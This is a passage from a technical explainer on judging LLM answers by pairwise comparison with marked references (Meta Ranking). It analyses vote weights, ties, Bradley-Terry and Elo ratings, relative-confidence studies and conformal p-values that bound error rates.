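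These comparisons determined which translations were sent to GPT-3.5. The average quality score from Chinese to English was 61.4, compared with 59.0 when translations were chosen at random, and from English to Chinese it was 67.1, compared with 64.8. One of the three metrics behind these averages, COMET, is closely related to COMETKiwi, which may make the result look better than it is.

### One comparison from prompt to result

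In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question is which terms are other names for the dependent variable in a regression: regressand, regressor, explained variable or explanatory variable. OpenChat-3.5 explained that the regressor is the independent variable, but still chose the option that included it. The correct option listed only the regressand and the explained variable. The reference and the judge's replies below are invented.

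1. The reference question asks for the price elasticity of demand when a 10% rise in price reduces the quantity sold by 5%. The reference answer divides −5% by 10% and gives −0.5. A teacher has marked it correct, but the prompt leaves out the mark.
2. The program puts the regression answer first and the elasticity answer second, and asks which is more likely to be correct. The judge notices that the regression answer contradicts itself and replies 2.
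3. The program swaps the two and asks again. The judge replies 1.
4. Both replies favour the elasticity answer, so the program records −1 for the target, along with the reference's mark of +1. If the second reply had been 2, the judge would have chosen the second position twice, and the program would have recorded 0.

Repeating this with the other four references takes eight more calls and gives five results for the target, each paired with a reference's mark.

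## Turning the comparisons into a verdict by weighted votes

Meta Ranking turns each comparison into a vote for or against the target, adds up the votes, and passes the target if the total is at least 0. The vote depends on the reference's mark, S (+1 or −1), and the recorded result of the comparison, r (+1, 0 or −1). The formula is

vote = S × δ(sgn(S) × r)

where sgn(S) is the sign of the mark, and δ(+1), δ(0) and δ(−1) are three weights that the user sets beforehand. Liu and colleagues require δ(+1) to be positive and δ(−1) to be negative.

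The product sgn(S) × r is +1 for the two results that are strong evidence, a win over a correct reference and a loss to an incorrect one, and −1 for the other wins and losses. For the MMLU exam questions, Liu and colleagues set δ(+1) = 1, δ(0) = 1 and δ(−1) = −0.5, which gives six possible votes:

| Reference's mark (S) | Target's result (r) | sgn(S) × r | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (+1) | Better (+1) | +1 | 1 | +1 |
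| Correct (+1) | Equal (0) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Correct (+1) | Worse (−1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect (−1) | Better (+1) | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Incorrect (−1) | Equal (0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Incorrect (−1) | Worse (−1) | +1 | 1 | −1 |

A tie gets a full vote because Liu and colleagues assume that a target ranked close to a correct reference is probably correct and that any other target is probably incorrect.

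Suppose three references are correct and two are incorrect. The target beats both incorrect ones (+0.5 each), ties with one correct one (+1) and loses to the other two (−0.5 each). The total is +1, so the target passes. If it had lost to all three correct references, the total would have been −0.5 and it would have failed.

Anyone implementing the rule has to work from the paper. In May 2025, the code repository, THUNLP-MT's *MetaRanking* (2024), still contained only a licence and a notice that the code would be released later.

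### Without ties, the rule only counts wins

In the table, winning a comparison instead of losing it raises the vote by 1.5, whether the reference is correct (from −0.5 to +1) or incorrect (from −1 to +0.5). A win over a correct reference adds twice as much as a win over an incorrect one, but a loss to a correct reference subtracts half as much as a loss to an incorrect one.

Take a correct references and b incorrect ones, and a judge that never declares a tie. A target that loses every comparison has a total of −0.5a − b, and each win adds 1.5. With w wins, the total is 1.5w − 0.5a − b, so the target passes if

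w ≥ (a + 2b) / 3

The verdict depends only on how many references the target beats, and the references' marks determine how many wins the target needs. With five references, it needs two wins if they are all correct and four if they are all incorrect. A judge that picked every winner by tossing a coin would pass 81% of targets in the first case and 19% in the second.

Even a judge that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one makes mistakes under this rule. The table gives the error rates for such a judge, assuming that it never declares a tie and that the target is equally likely to hold any rank among the correct answers if it is correct, or among the incorrect answers if it is incorrect.

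| Correct references | Incorrect references | (a + 2b) / 3 | Wins needed | Correct targets that fail | Incorrect targets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.00 | 3 | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 4 | 0% | 33% |

In the first row, a correct target competes with five other correct answers. A third of the time it comes last or second to last, and so gets fewer than two wins. In the fifth row, an incorrect target gets its three wins if it comes first or second among the five incorrect answers. With this judge, losing to an incorrect reference proves that the target is wrong, but under the rule three wins outweigh that loss.

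There are two good reasons to require more wins when more references are incorrect. Incorrect references are easier to beat, and if the references are a random sample of the generator's answers, many incorrect ones suggest that the next answer is probably incorrect too. The second reason doesn't apply if someone chose the mix of correct and incorrect references deliberately.

The mix of correct and incorrect reference answers often doesn't change the number of wins needed. At LLaMA-2's accuracy of 34%, about 83% of random sets of five contain one, two or three correct answers, and all of these sets require three wins, a simple majority. So with most sets, the unequal weights affect the verdict only through ties.

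### How ties count

With the MMLU weights, a tie with a correct reference counts as a win, and a tie with an incorrect one counts as a loss. In the worked example, the target has two wins and a tie that counts as a third win, which is more than the 2.33 it needs.

Accurate ties are very useful. A perfect judge would declare a tie when two answers are both correct or both incorrect, and otherwise pick the correct one. A correct target would then get a total of a + 0.5b and an incorrect one −0.5a − b, so the verdict would always be right, even if the references were all correct or all incorrect.

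Uninformative ties reduce accuracy because the reference's mark then decides the vote. A judge that called every pair equal would pass the target whenever at least half of the references were correct. At LLaMA-2's accuracy, about 77% of random sets of five references contain more incorrect answers than correct ones, so this judge would fail about 77% of targets and pass the rest, regardless of whether they were correct. Its accuracy would be about 59%, compared with 66% for calling every answer incorrect.

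The same problem arises when a program records "equal" because the judge chose the same position in both orders. Under the MMLU weights, that result counts as a full vote for the reference's mark, although it shows only the judge's position bias. Leaving the comparison out is safer. If no comparisons remain, the total is 0 and the target would pass, so the program should report that there is no verdict.

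For CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, Liu and colleagues used weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.25, again without deriving them. The same arithmetic gives a pass mark of (a + 4b) / 5 wins, so a target compared with five correct references needs one win. A tie counts as 0.6 of a win if the reference is correct and 0.4 if it is incorrect, so the verdict depends less on how the judge uses ties.

### With symmetric weights, the marks drop out

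Liu and colleagues used weights of 1, 0 and −1 for translation and for filtering training data. With these weights, if the marks are +1 and −1, a win adds 1, a loss subtracts 1 and a tie adds nothing, whether the reference is correct or incorrect. The target passes if it has at least as many wins as losses.

This is a version of Copeland's rule, an old method for ranking election candidates. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) describes it as +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) uses one point for a win and half a point for a tie, which produces the same order. The MMLU weights differ from Copeland's rule in that the value of a tie depends on the opponent's mark.

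Counting wins is a good way to put many items in order. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) proved that it finds the top items with close to the fewest comparisons possible, without assuming a particular model of the outcomes. Each item's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen item. The guarantee requires the scores just above and just below the cut-off for the top items to differ by at least 8√(log n / npr), where n is the number of items, p is the chance of making each comparison and r is the number of rounds. For one target and five references, with one comparison per pair, the required difference is about 4.4. The scores are probabilities and can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee does not cover a set this small.

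Even a correct ranking needs a cut-off to separate right answers from wrong ones. The references' right or wrong marks could provide one, but symmetric weights leave them out of the calculation. Suppose the target and all five references are incorrect. The perfect judge described above declares five ties, so the total is 0 and the wrong answer passes. A correct target would score +5 and also pass, so with these references the rule passes every answer.

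Requiring a total above 0 would solve this problem, but if all five references were correct, a correct target would tie with each of them, get a total of 0 and fail. The MMLU weights avoid both errors because a tie with an incorrect reference counts against the target and a tie with a correct one counts for it. When Liu and colleagues used symmetric weights to filter training data, they marked every reference +1, so an example that tied with all of them passed, as intended.

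### The argument that the total has the right sign

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the rule. Let T be the target's true score, which is +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. The argument has four steps:

1. If the judge compares correctly and T differs from S, the result r has the same sign as T − S. For example, a correct target beats an incorrect reference, and 1 − (−1) is positive.
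2. Because δ(+1) is positive and δ(−1) is negative, the weight has the same sign as sgn(S) × r.
3. Multiplying the weight by S cancels the sign of the mark. The vote therefore has the same sign as r, and so the same sign as T − S.
4. The average of T − S over all the references is the target's score minus the references' average score. The sum of the votes should therefore have approximately the same sign as this difference.

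A negative total would then mean that the target is worse than the average reference. However, the argument applies only when T and S differ, meaning one answer is correct and the other is incorrect. At LLaMA-2's accuracy, more than half of pairs are both correct or both incorrect, and the argument doesn't determine the vote for these pairs. A perfect judge would call them all equal, but the argument also places no condition on δ(0), the weight for ties.

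The pairs that the argument doesn't cover can reverse the verdict. Suppose the target and four references are correct, and the fifth reference is incorrect. The references' average score is 0.6, so the target's score minus the average is 0.4, and the target should pass. The judge correctly ranks the target above the incorrect reference, which adds 0.5. But it has to choose a winner in every comparison, and it ranks the target below the four correct references, which subtracts 2. The total is −1.5, so the correct target fails even though the judge was right about the only pair the argument covers.

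A target answer can also be as good as the average reference and still be incorrect. If the target and all the references are incorrect, the target's score minus the average is exactly 0. A rule that measured this difference perfectly and passed every target with a difference of 0 or more would therefore pass this incorrect answer.

Liu and colleagues say that the rule also works unchanged with continuous scores, such as measures of translation quality. With symmetric weights and positive scores, beating a reference adds that reference's score to the target's total, and losing to it subtracts the same amount. Suppose four reference translations score 50, 50, 50 and 90, with an average of 60, and the target's true score is 55. The target beats the first three (+150) and loses to the fourth (−90), so its total is +60 and it passes despite being below average. This happens even though every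 comparison is correct, because the votes don't reflect how far apart the scores are.

A reference with a mark of 0 casts no vote. This can happen in the two-model system when the mark is the cheap model's score minus the stronger model's. On exam questions, the mark is 0 if both models were right or both were wrong. LLaMA-2 answered 34% of the English questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 53%, so about 49% of references would have a mark of 0 if the two models' successes were independent. The real share is probably higher, because both models tend to fail on hard questions. If every reference has a mark of 0, the total is 0 and the system keeps the cheap model's answer, which is sensible because the references give no sign that the stronger model would do better.

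### Setting the weights from data

Weights can be calculated from each voter's accuracy instead of set by hand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study experts who vote on a yes-or-no question. If the experts' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the rule with the fewest errors gives each expert a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that expert's chance of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who is right half the time gets 0.

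Meta Ranking treats each reference as an expert, but a win and a loss against the same reference can provide different amounts of evidence. The same principle gives each result its own vote, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is for a correct target than for an incorrect one. In the earlier invented example, a win over "Paris" gets a vote of log(5/1) = +1.61 and a loss gets log(95/99) = −0.04. For the harder reference, which correct targets beat 70% of the time and incorrect targets 30%, the votes are +0.85 and −0.85.

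The MMLU weights similarly give a win over a correct reference a larger vote than a loss to it. Simply counting wins is reasonable when a win rather than a loss adds about the same amount against every reference. The derived votes almost meet this condition, since the difference between a win and a loss is 1.65 for "Paris" and 1.69 for the harder reference. The two differences would be equal if being correct multiplied the target's odds of winning by the same factor against every reference, as it does in a simple latent-score model.

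If correct and incorrect answers are not equally likely to begin with, the best rule also adds the log odds that a new answer is correct. With five of the harder references, a target needs two wins under this rule if the generator is right 90% of the time, three if it is right 34% of the time, and four if it is right 10% of the time. The MMLU weights also require two wins when all five references are correct and four when all are incorrect, so they adjust by about the right amount in this example, provided that the mix of references reflects the generator's error rate.

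Estimating the weights from a few trial comparisons is risky. If a reference gave the right verdict on all ten trial answers, its estimated accuracy would be 100% and its weight would be infinite, so it would outweigh all the other references combined. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. The reference with the perfect record would then get 0.5, and one that was right seven times out of ten would get 0.2. The cautious rule prevents a lucky trial from giving one reference unlimited influence, but it can't take full advantage of a single excellent reference.

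Berend and Kontorovich consider the independence of the votes the only truly restrictive assumption, and Meta Ranking is likely to violate it. The same judge makes every comparison and the same target appears in all of them, so a judge that likes the target's style may prefer it to every reference. A majority of five independent votes, each right 70% of the time, is right 84% of the time, but if all five always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Adding more references of the same kind doesn't help in that case.

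## Scoring answers from many comparisons

Counting wins is fair when every target faces the same references. If one target faces strong references and another faces weak ones, three wins out of five don't mean the same thing for both. A rating model allows for this by giving each answer a latent score, an unobserved number that determines how often it wins. It estimates the scores that best fit all the comparisons together. These scores form a graded scale, so a user can check the most doubtful answers first.

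### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each answer i a positive strength s_i. The probability that it beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An answer with a strength of 4 therefore beats one with a strength of 2 in two thirds of comparisons, and beats one with a strength of 1 in four fifths of them. The latent score is the logarithm of the strength.

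Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose 15 teachers compare three economics answers: a correct reference, a target and an incorrect reference. Each teacher judges all three pairs. Eleven prefer the correct reference to the target, eleven prefer the target to the incorrect reference, and eleven prefer the correct reference to the incorrect one. The correct reference has 11 + 11 = 22 wins, the target has 4 + 11 = 15, and the incorrect reference has 4 + 4 = 8. We can fit the strengths by hand:

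1. Start with a strength of 1 for every answer.
2. For each answer, divide 15 by the sum of its strength and an opponent's strength. Do this for both opponents and add the results. In the first round, this gives 15/2 + 15/2 = 15 for every answer.
3. Divide the answer's wins by that total to get its new strength. The first round gives 22/15 = 1.47, 15/15 = 1 and 8/15 = 0.53.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new strengths until they stop changing.

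Only the ratios between the strengths matter, so the table sets the incorrect reference to 1 after each round.

| | Correct reference | Target | Incorrect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Final | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The final strengths give the correct reference 15 × 4/6 + 15 × 4/5 = 22 expected wins, which matches its actual total. The match isn't exact for every pair, since the correct reference has 12 expected wins against the incorrect one but actually won 11 times.

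All three answers faced the same opponents equally often, so the strengths put them in the same order as the win counts. The model becomes useful when answers face different opponents. For example, an answer that wins half its comparisons gets a strength of 4 if its opponents all have a strength of 4, but a strength of 1 if they all have a strength of 1.

An answer that wins every comparison has no best finite strength, because raising its strength always makes the results more probable. This will happen often when each target has only five comparisons. The usual remedy, which Shrivastava and colleagues use, is to penalize extreme scores.

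The basic model also treats all judges as equally good. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge a sensitivity, which multiplies the difference between two latent scores. A judge with a sensitivity near 0 chooses almost at random, so its comparisons have little influence. In the paper's simulations with unequal judges, the basic model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time. More comparisons lowered that percentage further, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

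Sensitivity measures how closely a judge follows the fitted ranking, which may not order answers by correctness. If four judges prefer long answers and a fifth prefers correct ones, the fifth may get the lowest sensitivity. Marked references can reveal this problem by showing which judges rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo, the rating system used in chess, updates the ratings after each comparison instead of fitting them all at once. The winner gains points and the loser loses the same number. The number is small if the winner was the favourite and large if it was not.

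In Shrivastava and colleagues' version of Elo, every answer starts at 1,000. With their default settings, a win adds 400 × (1 − p), where p is the winner's probability of winning according to the ratings before the comparison. When two new answers meet, p is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,200 and the loser falls to 800. If they meet again and the same answer wins, it gains 36 points. If the other answer wins, it gains 364 and leads by 1,164 to 836. Each answer has then won once, so Bradley-Terry would rate them equally, but Elo ranks the more recent winner higher. Smaller steps or repeated passes through the comparisons can reduce this dependence on order.

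TrueSkill extends Elo by representing each rating as a normal distribution, where the mean is the best estimate and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. In the same study, ratings start at the default mean of 25 and standard deviation of 8.3. Each comparison moves the means, and the uncertainty shrinks with more comparisons. An answer with only a few comparisons keeps a wide distribution, which shows that its rating is not yet reliable.

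### From a rating to a probability of being correct

The comparisons determine the order of the answers and their relative spacing, but not whether any of them is correct, because three correct answers could produce the same results as three incorrect ones. In the teachers' example, multiplying all three strengths by ten would leave every winning probability unchanged, so the target's strength of 2 does not show whether it is correct. When the judges' sensitivities are unknown, the distances between answers have no fixed unit either. Xu and colleagues prove that doubling all the latent scores and halving all the sensitivities leaves the probabilities unchanged.

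The references' marks make it possible to turn a rating into an estimated probability of being correct. Suppose someone has marked 20 references, ten correct and ten incorrect, and a judge has compared them all with each other. This takes 190 pairs, or 380 calls in both orders, but it only has to be done once. Eight of the ten highest-rated references are correct, as are two of the other ten. The program then compares a new target with the references, keeping their ratings fixed so that the target is rated on the same scale. If the target lands in the upper half, its estimated probability of being correct is 80%, because eight of the ten references there are correct.

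Logistic regression gives a smoother estimate, so that a target just above the middle doesn't get the same probability as one at the top. It fits the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bθ))

where θ is the latent score, and a and b are the values that best predict the references' marks. Both methods assume that a given rating means the same thing for every question.

With so few references, the estimate is rough. If eight out of ten are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 49% to 94%. The estimated probability alone therefore can't guarantee a maximum error rate.

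The estimate also needs adjusting if the mix of references was chosen deliberately. Half of these 20 references are correct, but LLaMA-2 was right only 34% of the time. For a new LLaMA-2 answer, odds of 4 to 1 in the balanced set become 4 × 0.34/0.66, or about 2.1 to 1, so the estimated probability falls from 80% to 67%.

Treating a rating as a probability without using right-or-wrong marks can create false findings. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The researchers had each model compare its confidence in pairs of questions, rescaled the resulting Elo and TrueSkill ratings to between 0 and 1, and measured overconfidence as the average rating minus the accuracy. Weaker models appeared overconfident, and stronger ones appeared well calibrated or underconfident.

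Elo ratings would tend to produce this pattern whatever the models' real confidence. When one question gains points, another loses the same number, so the average rating stays at its starting value. After rescaling, that average depends only on the highest and lowest ratings. A model with 30% accuracy and one with 90% could therefore both average 0.5, which would make the weaker model seem overconfident by 20 percentage points and the stronger one underconfident by 40. Weaker models also overestimate themselves in the study's measurements of stated confidence, which avoid this problem.

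### The relative confidence study

The largest test of rating answers across questions is the 2025 study by Shrivastava and colleagues. They tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets. Eight datasets were MMLU subjects such as law and econometrics. The others included GPQA's graduate-level science questions, MedQA's medical questions, and three tests of commonsense reasoning.

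Each model first answered all the questions. The program then paired each question with up to 15 others chosen at random, showed the model both questions with its answers, and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. The model could not choose a tie. Elo, TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry each turned the choices into ratings.

The study compared these ratings with two kinds of absolute grading. In direct scoring, the model gives a confidence from 0 to 1 along with its answer. In self-consistency, it answers the question 15 times, and a program combines the answers and confidences into a single answer and score.

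The main measure was selective-classification AUC, which is different from AUROC. It is the average of the accuracies for the top 1% of answers ranked by confidence, the top 2%, and so on up to the whole set. For example, if only the third-ranked of four answers is wrong, the accuracies are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average is 0.85. Moving the wrong answer to the bottom raises the average to 0.94. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's overall accuracy, so a high AUC can simply mean that the model answers most questions correctly.

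The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, using the best of the three rating methods for each model.

| Model | AUC, direct | AUC, self-consistency | AUC, relative | AUROC, direct | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
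| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Relative confidence had a higher AUC than direct scoring by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and than self-consistency by 1.7, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing over self-consistency. These averages use the best rating method for each model, picked after seeing the results, which could have inflated the gains. Using TrueSkill for every model gives nearly the same averages, 3.5 and 1.6 points.

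The advantage over direct scoring holds for every model on both AUC and AUROC, but the advantage over self-consistency is less certain. Most of it comes from Llama, and without Llama the average gain is 0.9 points. On AUROC, self-consistency did better for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. The results on the two measures may differ because self-consistency can change the model's answers as well as its confidence, which affects AUC through accuracy.

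The results also varied by subject. On college chemistry, Llama's AUC was 75.1% with TrueSkill and 48.6% with self-consistency. On CommonsenseQA, self-consistency did better, with 92.0% compared with 86.8% for TrueSkill.

More comparisons increased the gain over self-consistency with the same number of calls, though GPT-4o's gain stopped growing after 10 calls. With 5, 10 and 15 calls per question, the gain was 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points for Llama and 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points for GPT-4o.

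Shrivastava and colleagues ran two further tests with GPT-4o. Asking the model to explain its choice lowered the AUC slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, and it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. Hiding the answers lowered the AUC to 81.9%, only 2.1 points below direct scoring, where the model gave its answer and confidence together. This suggests that the method's performance comes partly from judging how difficult the questions are. However, the researchers also changed the wording to ask which question was more difficult, so hiding the answers may not explain the entire drop.

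For Meta Ranking, the study is evidence that models can usefully compare answers to different questions. It is not evidence that those comparisons can establish whether an answer is correct, because the compared answers are not marked right or wrong and the study measures only how well they are ordered. The program scales each set of ratings from 0 to 1, so even if all 250 answers in a dataset were correct, one would still get a confidence of 0. The researchers did make limited use of known answers, tuning the rating methods on 100 held-out questions where a dataset had enough of them.

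All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and the gains may not carry over to newer ones. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute Claude's small gain to its good absolute judgments, which would suggest that relative confidence helps less as models improve. But GPT-4o had a slightly higher AUROC than Claude with direct scoring and still gained more from comparison.

### Placing exam scripts among marked examples

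Schools and exam boards have long graded essays by comparing them, a method called comparative judgement. Teachers choose the better script in each pair, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each script. This takes a lot of reading, because every script has to appear in several pairs. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, point out that faster judgements may not make up for the repeated reading.

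Using fixed examples reduces the work. In Humphry and Heldsinger's *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing* (2020), teachers first compared 160 narratives by primary school pupils, and a Bradley-Terry model placed the narratives on a scale. The researchers chose some of them as exemplars and described the features that distinguished each level. Other teachers then graded each new piece by finding the most similar exemplar and assigning the piece the same position on the scale.

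An earlier study by the same researchers, which used exemplars without written descriptions, found that each teacher's scores had an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.98 with the other teachers' scores. This strong agreement doesn't show that the scores were right, since teachers who shared a bias would also agree. The exemplars' positions on the scale came from comparisons, so they measure how good the writing is relative to other pupils' work, and someone still has to decide which position counts as a pass.

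Exam boards have a closer equivalent of the marked reference. They need to know whether this year's exam was harder than last year's, so that a grade requires the same standard in both. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes a method in which judges compare scripts from the two exams after examiners have marked them in the usual way. Logistic regression then estimates the difference in difficulty from the marks and the judges' choices. If judges are evenly split between scripts with 52 marks this year and scripts with 55 last year, this year's exam was about three marks harder, and a grade boundary of 55 becomes 52. (The numbers are invented.)

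This is a cross-question comparison, because the two scripts come from different exam papers. Comparative judgement was a key source of data for setting grade boundaries in three qualifications in autumn 2020, according to *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient to set …* (2025). But each exercise uses many pairs of scripts to estimate a single difference between two exams, so it is only weak evidence for judging single answers.

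Exam boards also use marked scripts to check the markers. Walland and Benton describe how boards add scripts that senior examiners have already marked to junior markers' piles, then compare the two sets of marks. A program could check a model judge in the same way by occasionally presenting a marked reference as if it were a target.

### Scoring essays by predicted differences

A win or a loss doesn't show how far apart two answers are. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Essay Scoring via Pairwise Contrastive Regression*, trained a model to predict the difference in score between a new essay and a reference essay. Adding the reference's known score gives an estimate for the new essay, and averaging over M references gives the final score:

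score = (1/M) × Σ (predicted difference from reference m + known score of reference m)

Suppose three references have scores of 6, 8 and 10, and the predicted differences between the new essay and each of them are +2.5, +1 and −0.5. Adding each difference to its reference's score gives estimates of 8.5, 9 and 9.5, so the new essay gets a 9. Because the references' scores fix the scale, the method needs no separate step to turn a rating into a mark.

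The model can't have a position bias. It converts each essay into a list of numbers separately, subtracts one list from the other, and calculates the score difference from the result, so swapping the essays only changes the sign of the difference. But it therefore never processes the two essays together. Like COMETKiwi in Liu and colleagues' translation experiments, it comes close to absolute grading, with the references providing the scale.

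Xie and colleagues tested the model on about 13,000 student essays answering eight prompts. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. The model averaged 0.817, compared with 0.794 for the best earlier system. A version that predicted each essay's score directly, without references, got 0.770, so learning from differences helped.

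Adding references improved the results until there were about 40, after which the gains levelled off. Choosing references at random worked better than taking one from each part of the score range (kappa of 0.817 versus 0.802). Random references also produced score differences more like those in the training data.

Getting these results took far more marked material than Meta Ranking uses. The model trained on 60% of the essays for each prompt, more than 1,000 for most prompts. It compared only essays on the same prompt, so a new exam question would need its own set of scored answers.

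Later systems use language models for the comparisons. *Rank-Then-Score* (2025) trains one to rank a new essay against two reference essays at each of several chosen scores. For Chinese essays scored from 40 to 100, the chosen scores are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The system uses a binary search, so it can start in the middle and move up or down depending on the result, and five chosen scores take at most three steps. *LCES* (2025) uses pairwise comparisons by language models without training them on scored essays. *Pair2Score* (2026) uses comparisons only in training. Its model first learns which of two essays is better, then uses what it has learned to score essays one at a time.

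## Setting a cut-off that bounds the error rate

A probability of correctness computed from a rating can be off by an unknown amount. Someone who acts on accepted answers may want a guarantee instead, such as that the rule accepts at most 5% of wrong answers. Ranking the target answer among incorrect references can provide that guarantee, however good or bad the judge is.

### The conformal p-value

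Give the target and each reference a score, with higher scores for answers that seem more likely to be correct. The score can be an absolute grade, a Bradley-Terry rating or a number of wins. The conformal p-value is then

p = (1 + number of incorrect references that score at least as high as the target) / (1 + number of references)

A low p-value means that few incorrect answers score as well as the target, which is evidence that the target is correct.

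The p-value's denominator can count only the incorrect references or all of them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a new case is an outlier from a set of normal cases. Here the incorrect answers are the normal cases and a correct answer is the outlier, so the denominator counts only incorrect references. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) counts all references. Suppose 30 of 100 references are incorrect, and two of those 30 score at least as high as the target. The p-value is 3/31, or 0.097, with only incorrect references in the denominator, and 3/101, or 0.030, with all of them.

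If the rule accepts every target with a p-value of 0.05 or less, its guarantee depends on which references are counted. Counting only incorrect references ensures that the rule accepts at most 5% of wrong answers. Counting all references ensures that at most 5% of all answers are both wrong and accepted, so if half of all answers are wrong, the rule can accept up to 10% of the wrong ones. In an example by Jin and Candès where half of the answers are wrong, it accepts more than 9% of the wrong ones.

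### Why the guarantee holds

Both guarantees require the references and the target to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. This is true if they are a random sample of one generator's answers to one pool of questions.

Suppose the p-value counts only incorrect references, and there are n of them. If the target is wrong, it is one of n + 1 wrong answers and, by exchangeability, is equally likely to hold any rank among them. Its p-value is k/(n + 1) or less only if it ranks in the top k, which has probability k/(n + 1), or lower if there are ties.

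The proof for the other p-value is similar. The target and all N references form a group of N + 1 answers. A wrong target gets a p-value of k/(N + 1) or less only if it is one of the k highest-scoring wrong answers in this group. There are at most k such answers, and the target is equally likely to be any answer in the group, so the chance that it is wrong and gets a p-value this low is at most k/(N + 1).

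Neither proof requires the judge to be accurate. A judge that scored answers at random would still accept only 5% of wrong answers, but also only 5% of right ones.

The scoring must treat the target and the references alike. For example, always putting the target first in the prompt would break the guarantee if the judge had a position bias. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) allows scores to depend on the whole pool of answers, provided that shuffling the pool doesn't change them. Comparing every pair in the pool in both orders and counting each answer's wins meets this condition. With 19 incorrect references, there are 171 pairs of references to compare once, plus 19 pairs for each new target.

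A shortcut is to count only the incorrect references that the target fails to beat. The 5% guarantee still holds if the target must beat all 19, because at most one answer in a pool of 20 can beat all the others. The guarantee is weaker if the cut-off allows one loss. An inconsistent judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so three answers can each lose only once. The chance that a wrong target loses at most once can therefore be as high as 3/20, compared with 2/20 for a consistent judge.

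### How many incorrect references it takes

A target that beats all 19 incorrect references has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. With only five incorrect references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so no answer can meet a cut-off of 0.05. The table shows how many answers someone has to mark, on average, to find enough incorrect ones.

| Incorrect references | Smallest p-value | Answers to mark if 66% are wrong | Answers to mark if 10% are wrong |
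|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 8 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 14 | 90 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 29 | 190 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 150 | 990 |

Meta Ranking uses five reference answers per subject, and usually only three or four of them are incorrect. With three incorrect answers, even a target answer that ranks above all of them has a p-value of 0.25.

The guarantee is an average over all possible reference sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can mislead everyone who relies on it. With 19 incorrect references and no tied scores, accepting only answers that outscore every incorrect reference lets through 5% of wrong answers on average. But the rate exceeds 5% for about 38% of reference sets (0.95¹⁹) and exceeds 10% for about 14% (0.9¹⁹). To be 95% sure that a particular set lets through no more than 5% of wrong answers, we need 59 incorrect references, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Bates and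 colleagues construct stricter p-values that give this kind of assurance for every cut-off at once.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a rule could accept 2% of wrong answers in economics and 8% in law. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found such a difference with a method that removes doubtful claims from an answer. The remaining text was correct much less often for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. The simplest remedy is to use a separate set of references for each subject, but this requires marking many more answers. The guarantee also no longer applies when real targets differ from the references in other ways, as they can.

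### Two meanings of a 5% error rate

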